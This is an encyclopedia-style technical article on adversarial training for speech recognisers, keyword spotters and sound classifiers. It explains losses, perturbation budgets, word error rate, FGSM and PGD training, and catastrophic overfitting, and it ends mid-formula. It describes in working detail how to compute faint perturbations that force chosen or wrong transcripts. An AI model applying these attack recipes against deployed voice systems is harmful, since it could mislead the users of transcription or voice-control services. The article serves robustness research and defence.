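# Adversarial training of speech recognition and audio classification models

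## Speech models, adversarial perturbations and how both are measured

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. Before each update, an algorithm searches for the change to a training example that most increases the model's error, within a fixed size limit. The model then learns from the changed example paired with the correct answer. Researchers developed the method largely on image classifiers and then applied it to speech recognisers (which turn speech into text), keyword spotters (which detect a few fixed words) and sound classifiers (which name the kind of sound in an audio clip).

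Adversarial training addresses models' weakness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets them wrong. The added signal is called the perturbation and is usually written δ. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 recordings of ordinary speech, picked ten wrong sentences for each, and computed faint noise that made DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser, output the chosen sentence in every case.

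### From waveform to transcript

At the usual rate of 16,000 samples a second, a three-second recording of someone saying "turn off the kitchen light" is a list of 48,000 numbers, called the waveform, x. Each number is a 16-bit integer or, after rescaling, a fraction between −1 and 1. An attacker adds a perturbation, δ, to x number by number.

Most recognisers first convert the waveform into spectral features. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's Whisper, which cuts the signal into 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. For each window, Whisper computes the strength of the signal in 80 frequency bands and takes logarithms. The bands are spaced along the Mel scale, narrow at low pitches and wide at high pitches, roughly as human hearing resolves them. Our three seconds are now about 300 columns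 of 80 numbers, called a log-Mel spectrogram. DeepSpeech uses a coarser grid of 50 frames a second. Some newer models, such as wav2vec 2.0, have no fixed spectral step and learn features from the raw samples.

How a model turns the spectrogram into text depends on its architecture. Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and its decoder produces the transcript one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the audio and the tokens so far. DeepSpeech, which has no such decoder, outputs a probability distribution over characters for every frame, and a search procedure then finds a likely transcript.

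A keyword spotter only has to choose from a small set of classes. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four: "right", "left", other speech, and silence or noise. Given a clip of someone saying "left", the model assigns that class a probability of 0.8. Many such systems process segments of about a second, long enough to hold a whole keyword, and output one label for each. A typical sound classifier works in the same way, with labels such as "siren" or "dog bark". *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) points out that someone attacking a classifier can only choose from its existing labels, while a speech recogniser can output any sentence.

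### The losses, and why their gradients reach the waveform

A loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an untargeted attack adjusts the audio to raise it.

The usual loss for a keyword spotter is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. At a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If a perturbation lowers that probability to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30.

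Encoder-decoder recognisers use the same quantity once per token and add up the results:

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the correct transcript. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) started from this objective, feeding the decoder the true earlier characters at each step. In actual use the true characters are unavailable, so the decoder conditions on its own output and an early mistake can corrupt what follows. An adversarial perturbation that changes one word near the start may therefore spoil later words too.

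Recognisers like DeepSpeech are trained on recordings paired with transcripts, but nothing in the data marks which frame belongs to which letter. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves et al., 2006) solved this with the CTC loss, which sums over every possible alignment. The network may output a blank symbol as well as letters. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks turns an alignment into a transcript, so "a a b – – b", where "–" is the blank, becomes "abb". The blanks between the two b's keep them from being merged.

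A case with two frames can be done by hand. Suppose the correct transcript is "a", and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.3 in the second, with the remainder on the blank. Three alignments reduce to "a":

- "a a", with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- "a –", with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- "– a", with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

The total is 0.72 and the CTC loss is −log 0.72, or about 0.33. Real recordings have far more alignments, but dynamic programming computes the sum without listing them. The calculation assumes that the frames are independent of one another given the audio, an assumption Chan and colleagues set out to avoid.

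Both losses consist of sums, products and logarithms of the network's output probabilities, so they are differentiable with respect to each probability. The network's layers are differentiable too, and so are the spectral features: a Fourier transform is linear, the Mel bands are weighted sums, and the logarithm is smooth for positive values. The chain rule combines these derivatives into the gradient of the loss with respect to x. This gradient has one entry for each of the 48,000 samples, giving the direction in which to change that sample to raise the loss. Earlier attackers had found the spectral step hard to optimise through, but Carlini and Wagner did it. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, modified an encoder-decoder recogniser so that its gradients also reached the waveform. The search for the final transcript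 is not differentiable, but the attack does not need it because the loss scores the correct transcript directly.

### Kinds of attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker computes these gradients on the target model itself, which requires a copy of its parameters. An attacker without a copy can use a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on another model and applying it unchanged to the target. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, study a realistic case in which a company fine-tunes a public model such as Whisper and keeps the result private. The attacker works on the public original without querying the private model.

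Attacks can also be targeted, forcing an output that the attacker has chosen, or untargeted, only causing errors. Untargeted attacks can still cause a serious failure in a transcription service. Żelasko and colleagues treat them as denial of service, and their stronger perturbations left essentially nothing of the transcript intact. Carlini and Wagner underestimate untargeted attacks on speech when they argue that misspelling one word of a transcript does little for an adversary.

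### Measuring the size of a perturbation

With no limit on δ, an attack is trivial: replace the recording with another one. Every robustness figure therefore depends on a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change that the attacker may make. Two norms are common in audio. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single sample, and the L2 norm measures the total:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

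Neither number means much to a listener until one knows how loud the speech is. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) builds that in. It compares speech power with perturbation power, in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. To turn an SNR limit into an L2 budget for a given recording, Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, use ε = ‖x‖₂ / 10^(SNR/20). (Their printed definition of SNR has the 20 inside the logarithm, evidently a slip, since the conversion only works with it outside.)

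An L-infinity budget converts through the root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of the speech, a kind of average loudness. A perturbation with every sample at +ε or −ε has an RMS of exactly ε, and any other permitted perturbation has less. Hence:

SNR ≥ 20 · log₁₀(RMS of x / ε)

The table applies this to speech with an RMS of 0.1, on the scale where samples run from −1 to 1.

| SNR | Perturbation energy as a share of speech energy | Perturbation RMS as a share of speech RMS | Matching L-infinity budget ε |
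|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1/10,000 | 1% | 0.001 |
| 30 dB | 1/1,000 | 3.2% | 0.0032 |
| 27 dB | about 1/500 | 4.5% | 0.0045 |
| 20 dB | 1/100 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 dB | 1/10 | 32% | 0.032 |
| 0 dB | equal | 100% | 0.1 |

The values in the last column depend on how loud the speaker is. For someone four times quieter, an ε of 0.001 guarantees only 28 dB, so a study with one fixed ε tests quiet recordings against relatively louder noise. The value of ε also depends on the scale of the samples, and 0.001 on the fractional scale is about 33 on the 16-bit integer scale.

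Olivier and Raj suggest 20 dB as a rough threshold for noise that does not disturb comprehension and estimate that noise is imperceptible at 30 to 40 dB, but they warn that hearing does not follow these norms closely. Nafez and colleagues use 27 dB, which they describe as nearly imperceptible, though their own measurements are somewhat less favorable. An automatic intelligibility score was 0.97 out of 1, but a score for perceived quality was 3.0 on a scale with a maximum of about 4.5, mainly because a low hiss remains between words, where there is no speech to cover it.

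Some published decibel figures measure something other than SNR. Carlini and Wagner report a mean distortion of −31 dB for their first attack, comparing the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording. If the speech peaks at five times its RMS and the perturbation stays at its maximum throughout, −31 dB corresponds to an SNR of only 17 dB. A perturbation with a few sharp peaks would have a much higher SNR at the same −31 dB, so there is no fixed conversion between the two measures.

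### Measuring the damage

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If a recogniser turns "turn off the kitchen light" into "turn on the chicken light please", it makes two substitutions and one insertion against five spoken words, so the WER is 3/5, or 60%. Insertions can raise the WER above 100%. If the speaker says "stop" and the transcript reads "it's top", there is one substitution and one insertion against one spoken word, so the WER is 200%. In one of the experiments by Żelasko and colleagues, the WER reached 485.7%.

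WER also counts harmless differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before scoring lowered the WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets, often because of a minor difference such as a space inside a contraction. Two studies that standardise text differently can therefore report different WERs for the same output, even without an attack.

Under attack, the reference transcript matters as much as the score. Żelasko and colleagues keep three figures apart. Clean WER is the error rate on unattacked speech. Ground-truth WER compares the output under attack with what the speaker said, so a high value means a damaging attack. Target WER compares the output with the attacker's chosen sentence, and there a *low* value means that the attack worked. When they ran a targeted attack on DeepSpeech 2 directly, the ground-truth WER was 102.4% and the target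 WER 5.1%. When they instead computed the perturbation on their encoder-decoder model and transferred it to DeepSpeech 2, the target WER was 99.5%, a complete failure for the attacker, and yet the ground-truth WER was still 81.2%. Anyone who looked only at the target figure would have called the system safe. (These perturbations were fairly loud, which the researchers suggest as an explanation for the damage.)

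Keyword spotters and sound classifiers are measured by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under attack. If a model gets 940 of 1,000 clips right normally and 520 right after an attacker perturbs each one, its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 52%. The 52% applies only to that attack and perturbation budget. A stronger attack might cause errors that the first one did not, so measured robust accuracy is an optimistic estimate of worst-case performance, as is a low WER under attack.

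### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole method into one formula. With θ for the model's parameters and y for the correct label or transcript, adversarial training looks for

min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the model fixed and finds the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss largest. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. For each batch of recordings, it computes perturbations against the current parameters, then updates the parameters on the perturbed batch. It must compute new perturbations each time because those that increased the loss under earlier parameters may no longer do so.

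A first-order approximation, which Nafez and colleagues write out, shows why faint noise can do so much harm. For a small L-infinity budget, the inner maximum is roughly

L(θ, x, y) + ε · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

The sum runs over every sample. Each sample contributes only a tiny amount, but a three-second clip has 48,000 of them, and the attacker can push them all in the harmful direction at once. Random noise of the same size pushes some samples in the harmful direction and others in the opposite direction, so most of the effect cancels. Adversarial training can therefore be seen as penalising the total sensitivity of the loss to the waveform.

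Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates it with a single gradient step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) with many small ones. If the approximation is poor, the model learns to resist weak perturbations although stronger ones exist within the same budget. Encouragingly, when Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. But those images were small, with at most a few thousand numbers each. Results for speech look less consistent. Olivier and Raj found that recognisers built on Transformers (the attention-based architecture that Whisper also uses) were harder to attack with PGD than older recurrent ones, but easier to attack with Carlini and Wagner's method. A good score against PGD may therefore be partly due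 to PGD failing to find the strongest perturbations.

### Other methods with the same name

Speech researchers use "adversarial training" for two other techniques, neither of which requires an attacker. One of them, domain-adversarial training, can leave the audio unchanged. It attaches a second classifier to the recogniser's internal features and trains that classifier to predict the speaker or the accent. The recogniser is trained to produce features that make this prediction fail, so that the recogniser depends less on who is talking.

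The other technique is training with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces synthetic data and a discriminator learns to tell it from real data. Speech synthesis uses this technique to make natural-sounding waveforms. The shared name can cause confusion even within one article. Żelasko and colleagues use "adversarial training" for training on perturbed audio, a defence they decided against, and later for the GAN training of the WaveGAN vocoder. This vocoder, a network that rebuilds speech from its spectrogram, is one of the defences they tested instead.

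## Single-step (FGSM) training as data augmentation

The way to approximate the inner maximum with the least computation is to assume that the loss is linear over the short distance the attacker can move. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy based the fast gradient sign method on this assumption in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). When speech researchers took up the method in 2018, they mostly wanted recognisers that work better in noisy places. Protection from attackers was a secondary concern, and some never tested it.

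### From the gradient to the perturbation

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small δ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

An L-infinity budget limits each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to +ε, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. Hence the FGSM formula:

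δ = ε · sign(g)

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient g, and therefore the perturbation δ = ε · sign(g). Substituting δ into the expansion gives the sensitivity penalty ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ = Σ |gᵢ| is the L1 norm of the gradient. Training on FGSM examples approximately adds this penalty to the ordinary loss. The training program treats δ as a constant during the update, but this doesn't affect the approximation, because sign(g) changes only where an entry of g crosses zero. If the program also trains on the clean recording, the two losses add up to about 2L + ε‖g‖₁, which halves the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary loss.

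For a one-second clip with 16,000 samples and a mean absolute gradient of 0.05, an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.001 raises the loss by about 16,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.8. If a keyword spotter gave the correct word a probability of 0.8 before the attack, its loss rises from 0.22 to about 1.02 and the probability drops to 0.36. For speech with an RMS of 0.1, the SNR is 40 dB. A perturbation of the same size with random signs would typically change the loss by only about 0.006, assuming all gradient entries have equal magnitude.

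For logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights w, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation, which lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖₁. This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. In FGSM training, however, the term is inside the loss function, so its effect fades on examples the model already classifies correctly by a wide margin, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights even then. A deep network behaves similarly as long as the linear approximation holds. When it classifies a clip correctly with high confidence, the cross-entropy is nearly flat, so g is small and the penalty almost disappears.

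### Sun and colleagues' algorithm

Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, worked with an older type of recogniser. A convolutional network assigns each frame to one of about 2,000 classes, each a piece of a speech sound in a particular context, and a separate search with a language model turns these classes into words. An alignment program had already matched every training frame to its correct class, so the loss was plain cross-entropy and there was no need for CTC. For each mini-batch, the training program does the following:

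1. It updates the parameters on the clean mini-batch in the ordinary way.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs of that mini-batch.
3. It adds +ε or −ε to every input number, depending on the sign of the gradient.
4. It pairs the perturbed copies with the original labels and updates the parameters a second time.

FGSM computes perturbations from the model's current parameters, so they change during training, whereas ordinary augmentation adds café noise or echo from a fixed collection.

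The inputs are spectral features, not waveform samples. In the main experiment, each input consisted of 11 frames with 40 Mel bands, or 440 numbers, and ε was 0.3. If the features are plain natural logarithms of band energy, this ε makes every band in every frame either 35% stronger or 26% weaker. The perturbed features may not match any possible recording, because neighbouring frames overlap in time and cannot change independently in real audio. This hardly matters for augmentation, but an attacker would need features that actual sound can produce.

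Sun and colleagues' stated goal was better recognition of natural recordings. They call their method data augmentation and use "adversarial training" only for the domain-adversarial technique. Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) later pointed out in *MIXPGD* that Sun and colleagues did not test the trained models against attacks.

The main test was Aurora-4, a benchmark of read newspaper sentences with simulated noise. The training set had 7,138 utterances of clean and noisy speech recorded with two microphones, so the baseline model was already trained on noisy speech. The researchers also tried teacher-student training, in which a teacher network hears the clean version of a sentence and a student network hears the noisy version. The student learns from the correct labels and the teacher's output probabilities, weighted equally. The table gives the WER in percent.

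| Training | A: clean | B: noisy | C: clean, channel distortion | D: noisy, channel distortion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.21 | 6.08 | 6.41 | 18.11 | 11.05 |
| FGSM examples | 3.51 | 5.84 | 5.79 | 14.75 | 9.49 |
| Teacher-student | 2.86 | 5.49 | 5.25 | 15.80 | 9.70 |
| Teacher-student and FGSM examples | 3.08 | 5.42 | 4.89 | 13.09 | 8.50 |
| Teacher-student and random signs | 3.62 | 5.69 | 5.60 | 14.89 | 9.48 |

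Teacher-student training accounts for a good part of the reported 23% relative reduction in WER on Aurora-4, from 11.05% to 8.50%. FGSM examples alone gave a 14.1% reduction. WER on the clean set A rose by 9.4% in relative terms, but this has little effect on the average because sets B and D contain six sevenths of the test utterances.

For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the gradient's signs with random ones and kept everything else the same, including the amount of training data. The average was barely different from that of teacher-student training alone, and results on sets A, B and C got worse. On set D, random signs brought about a third of the improvement that FGSM did. So most of FGSM's benefit came from the direction of the perturbation, at least when combined with a teacher.

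Gains were smaller on CHiME-4, a benchmark of sentences spoken to a tablet on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and on streets. With an ε of 0.1, the WER fell from 30.55% to 28.82% on real recordings and from 26.57% to 25.16% on simulated ones. It fell in every environment, including from 43.95% to 41.00% on the real bus recordings, the hardest set.

### Recognisers with an attention decoder

A year later, *Adversarial regularization for attention based end-to-end robust speech recognition* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to encoder-decoder models for Mandarin. It tested FGSM and a related technique, local distributional smoothness, which needs no correct transcript and penalises the model when a small perturbation changes its output probabilities. On AISHELL-1, a public Mandarin corpus, the character error rate (the WER's counterpart for single characters) fell by 18.4%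 on noisy speech and by 16.7% on clean speech, where the 2018 recogniser had got worse. On the larger AISHELL-2 corpus the reductions were 7.0 to 12.2%. The gain shrinks as the training data grow and cover more environments, so a recogniser trained on far more speech may improve less than the 2018 one did.

Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, used a model whose encoder feeds both a CTC output and an attention decoder. They again perturbed log-Mel features. Summing the decoder's loss over the whole sentence can obscure a perturbation that would badly disrupt one word, so they computed a gradient for each short window of tokens, normalised each gradient, and summed them before taking the sign. In a trial on synthetic speech, the model transcribed "Peter Piper picked a peck of pickled peppers" as "huter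 reperber picked a pick of piggle pebpers". A hybrid version combines half of this perturbation with half of a CTC-based one.

The loss was computed with the model's own transcript instead of the correct one. This guards against label leaking, in which a network learns to infer the correct label from the FGSM perturbation because the perturbation is such a simple function of that label. For a similar reason, ε was drawn at random between 0 and 0.3. Training ran normally for five epochs (passes through the data), then for another five with adversarial examples added with a probability of 5%.

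The recordings were public talks from the TED-LIUM v2 corpus. These are the WERs in percent when the CTC output and the decoder have equal weight and there is no extra language model:

| Model | Ordinary test set | FGSM-perturbed test set | White noise, 30 dB | White noise, 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 50 million parameters | 18.6 | 89.9 | 21.3 | 68.3 |
| Decoder-based FGSM training, 14 million | 16.9 | 56.8 | 18.9 | 65.0 |
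| Hybrid FGSM training, 14 million | 16.5 | 58.6 | 18.7 | 65.8 |

The baseline is a different model, with more layers and over three times the parameters, and nobody trained the small model without adversarial examples. The smaller network may suit a corpus of about 200 hours better, and given how few adversarial examples the program used, I would not attribute much of the two-point gain on ordinary speech to them. The improvement under attack is much larger and harder to explain by size alone, although a transcript with a WER of 57% is still useless. The model was also tested only against the single-step attack used in training.

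### Keyword spotters

A keyword spotter in a smart speaker can fail by missing the keyword (a false reject) or by activating when nobody said it (a false alarm). Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but increases false rejects, so researchers compare false reject rates at a fixed false alarm rate.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Improving End-to-end Attention-based Small-footprint Keyword Spotting*, treated everyday misses and false alarms as natural adversarial examples. They generated FGSM examples that badly degraded the performance of a well-trained keyword spotter, then retrained it with these examples added to the data. On recordings from a smart speaker, the false reject rate (the share of keywords missed) fell by a relative 45.6% at one false alarm per hour.

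*Virtual Adversarial Training for DS-CNN Based Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Wang, Sun and Xie, 2019), from the same group, moved the adversarial part from the data into the loss by adding a term that measures how smooth the model's output distribution is around each input. On speech recorded from a distance with a microphone array, this cut false rejects by 31.9% compared with normal training and by 10.3% compared with augmentation. If both figures refer to the same false-alarm rate, augmentation alone cut false rejects by about 24% here, roughly half its reduction on the earlier data.

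Neither comparison shows how much adversarial examples help a keyword spotter that already trains on plenty of noise. An experiment at Meta gives some idea, though it used eight-step PGD instead of FGSM. In *Disentangled Training with Adversarial Examples for Robust Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the baseline already trained with added background noise and SpecAugment, a technique that distorts the spectrogram. At a false accept rate of 1%, simply mixing in adversarial examples reduced false rejects from 11.98% to 10.04% in loud noise (10 dB SNR), but only from 6.28% to 6.20% in milder noise (20 dB).

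The improvement was larger when the network kept separate normalisation statistics for clean and perturbed audio. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations by their mean and variance over the current batch, and perturbed examples distort these values for the clean ones. When the adversarial examples had their own statistics, which the spotter discards after training, false rejects fell to 8.59% and 5.77%. Adding separate statistics for every kind of augmented data lowered them to 7.15% and 4.98%. The drop to 7.15% is the 40% reduction that Meta's researchers report in their abstract. Their table includes no model with separate statistics but without adversarial examples, so some of the 40% may have little to do with adversarial examples. On Google's public Speech Commands dataset, plain mixing raised accuracy from 97.32% to 97.64%, a difference of about 20 clips in a test set of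 roughly 6,500.

### Why one-step training can fail against stronger attacks

FGSM uses only the gradient of the loss at the clean input and takes a single step to the edge of the perturbation budget. Suppose the loss for a clip is 0.2 at the clean input, rises to 3 a third of the way along that step, and falls to 0.1 at the end. FGSM would return the endpoint, where the loss is 0.1, while PGD would find the peak because it takes smaller steps. A network trained with FGSM can therefore lower its training loss by learning a loss surface on which the full step ends at a harmless perturbation, even though damaging ones remain within the budget.

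Image classifiers fail in this way. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, called the failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ε of 8/255 of the pixel range. After plain FGSM training, accuracy was 85.18% on clean images and 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack. The collapse is sudden. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which accuracy under PGD-10 fell sharply around the 13th epoch, just as accuracy under FGSM rose sharply, so someone who monitored only FGSM accuracy would have thought the model had become much more robust.

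Two other observations fit this account. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) tracked training on handwritten digits and found that, after an initial phase, FGSM quickly stops producing useful perturbations, so the model continues training without real adversarial examples. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some perturbations *lower* the loss, as in the example above. A few of these appear before the collapse, and penalizing them can prevent it.

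Wong and colleagues' remedy was to take the gradient step from a random point within the budget. This raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.06%, compared with 50.69% for seven-step PGD training. But doubling the step to 2ε brought accuracy back to 0.00%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation smaller on average, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. At larger budgets, random starts are no longer enough to prevent the collapse. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) avoided it at those budgets by using stronger noise and not clipping the result back to the budget, still with a single gradient step.

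It is less clear whether the same thing happens on audio. The best evidence comes from speaker recognition, the task of identifying who is talking. In *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020), which used an ε of 0.002, an FGSM-trained model was 97.64% accurate on clean speech and 57.04% accurate under FGSM, but only 14.86%, 11.05% and 9.59% accurate under three PGD attacks. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), Jati, Hsu and colleagues found that FGSM training was the weakest defence they compared and that it reduced clean accuracy more than PGD training did. FGSM training with a very large ε of 0.1 in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) produced a model that did better on attacked audio than on clean audio, as one would expect from label leaking.

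One-step training clearly can fail on audio. But these scores are from finished models, so they can't show whether robustness dropped suddenly during training, as it does in catastrophic overfitting. The 57.04% accuracy under FGSM also looks unlike a full collapse, in which accuracy under FGSM usually jumps. FGSM training may have given this model only weak protection from the start. Measuring accuracy under PGD after each epoch would settle the question.

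For sound classifiers, *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020) used FGSM because stronger attacks took too much time and memory, and warned that the trained models might not withstand those attacks. The FGSM-trained speech recogniser that Huq and colleagues tested had nearly the same WER under FGSM (40.23%) as under PGD with 100 steps (40.45%). However, their ε was only 0.00004, and FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is most accurate for such small perturbations.

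## Multi-step (PGD) training of speech recognisers

Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes a new gradient after each small step, so it can follow a loss that curves within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a multi-step version of FGSM. Besides the repeated steps, it adds only a projection, which brings the perturbation back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

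### The training loop

A recogniser needs a sequence loss in place of a classifier's cross-entropy. *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (2023) puts the CTC loss into the min-max problem and uses PGD for the inner maximum. With an L-infinity budget ε, a step size α and K steps, the training program does the following for each mini-batch:

1. It draws a random starting perturbation δ, with every entry between −ε and +ε.
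2. It runs the recogniser on x + δ, computes the CTC loss against the correct transcript, and propagates the gradient back to the waveform.
3. It adds +α or −α to every entry of δ, following the sign of the gradient.
4. It clips every entry of δ to the range from −ε to +ε, and clips x + δ to the range of valid audio.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken K steps.
6. It holds δ fixed and updates the model's weights to lower the loss on x + δ.

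Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, +ε)

If ε = 0.001, α = 0.00025 and the entry of δ for one audio sample starts at 0.0006, a positive gradient moves that entry to 0.00085. A second positive gradient would move it to 0.0011, so the program clips it to 0.001. By the third step, the entries for the other 47,999 samples of a three-second clip have changed too, and the gradient for this one may have turned negative, which would move it back to 0.00075, a correction that single-step FGSM cannot make.

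The random start, which *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) also describes as typical, varies the point where the search begins. It also constrains the step size, because an entry that starts at −ε can only reach +ε if K · α is at least 2ε. Jati and colleagues trained their speaker recogniser with K = 10 and α = ε/5, which makes K · α exactly 2ε.

Many training procedures also include clean recordings in the weight update. Jati and colleagues, for example, filled half of each mini-batch with them. With or without clean recordings, K PGD steps add K forward and backward passes to every update.

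### Padding, loudness and features

Recordings, unlike the images in a training set, usually differ in size, so the program pads the shorter ones with zeros to process several at once. The main PGD experiment on a recogniser here is mixPGD, by Huq and colleagues, who link to a tutorial for their model, Nguyen's *Building an End-to-End Speech Recognition Model in PyTorch with AssemblyAI* (reposted in 2025). In the tutorial's code, the CTC loss receives the true length of each recording and ignores output frames beyond it. But the network's recurrent layers read the sequence in both directions, and when reading backward they process the padding before the speech, so the padding's contents can affect the transcript.

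If the attack is not restricted to the audio, it will also add noise to the padding and raise the loss that way. Real recordings have no such region, so the model learns to resist perturbations that cannot occur. Multiplying the perturbation δ by a mask of ones over the audio and zeros over the padding, after the random start and after every step, prevents this.

Utterances also differ in loudness. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) sets an SNR for its 50-step PGD attack and derives a separate L-infinity budget, ε, for each utterance, so quieter speech gets a proportionally smaller ε. The RMS used for the conversion must exclude padding. If a three-second recording is padded to twelve seconds to match another in its batch, including the zeros halves its RMS and therefore its ε.

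*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) uses L2 budgets instead, at target SNRs from 0 to 40 dB. Projection here scales down the whole perturbation by a single factor until its norm is within the limit. An L2 budget limits only the total energy, so the attacker can concentrate it in one part of the clip. In a three-second clip with an overall SNR of 30 dB, the attacker could put all the perturbation's energy into a single 0.3-second word, where the SNR would be only about 20 dB. The L-infinity budget above prevents this because it limits each sample separately.

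Finally, PGD needs the gradient with respect to the waveform in order to perturb the audio itself. Jati and colleagues made this possible by building the log-Mel calculation into the network as a fixed, differentiable layer. In Nguyen's code, the data loader computes the Mel spectrogram before passing it to the network. The gradient with respect to the network's input is therefore a gradient for the spectrogram, and ε limits changes to Mel values. Perturbing the waveform would require moving the spectrogram calculation into the model.

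### From the loss to the transcript

PGD maximises the loss, but a perturbation that raises the loss more can cause fewer word errors, and so a lower WER. A greedy decoder picks the most probable symbol in each frame, then merges repeats and removes blanks. Suppose that only two symbols are possible in a frame and the correct one has a probability of 0.95. A perturbation that lowers this to 0.55 adds about 0.55 to the frame's negative log probability but leaves the transcript unchanged. In another such frame, lowering the correct symbol's probability from 0.52 to 0.48 adds only 0.08, but the decoder now picks the wrong letter and may get the whole word wrong.

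Because a negative log probability has no upper limit, PGD can keep raising the loss by making the correct letters of an already misrecognised word less likely, which does not increase the WER. An attacker who wanted as many wrong words as possible would spread the perturbation across the utterance. Kürzinger and colleagues tried to do this for attention decoders by computing gradients window by window. The WER under PGD is therefore an optimistic estimate of the worst case, even when PGD maximises the loss perfectly.

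Results also depend on the decoder and the score. Huq and colleagues and *Hear No Evil* (2022), a study of recognisers trained on several tasks at once, used greedy decoding, so no language model could correct or add to the errors. *Hear No Evil* ran targeted PGD attacks and mainly reports the target WER, for which higher is better. Nguyen's code averages the WER over utterances instead of dividing total errors by total words. If a model gets a one-word utterance wrong and makes one mistake in a 19-word sentence, the average is 53% but the pooled WER is 10%.

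### What the inner step maximises

Most PGD training maximises the labelled loss, which for recognisers is usually CTC. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) objected that such supervised attacks are prone to label leaking. Using more attack steps reduces the leaking but increases training time proportionally. Zhang and Wang also objected that a supervised attack pushes every example towards the current decision boundary and ignores how the examples relate to each other.

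An unsupervised attack needs no transcript because it maximises the distance between the model's responses to the clean and perturbed inputs. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* uses the simplest version, in which PGD maximises the mean squared error between the two sets of final-layer features. This serves as a baseline attack alongside PGD on the CTC loss.

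Zhang and Wang's feature scattering measures the distance between whole batches. For a batch of n examples, let f be the network's output before the final softmax. The cost of matching clean example i with perturbed example j is

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ + δⱼ))

The optimal-transport distance is the cheapest way to match the two batches:

D = min over T of Σ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

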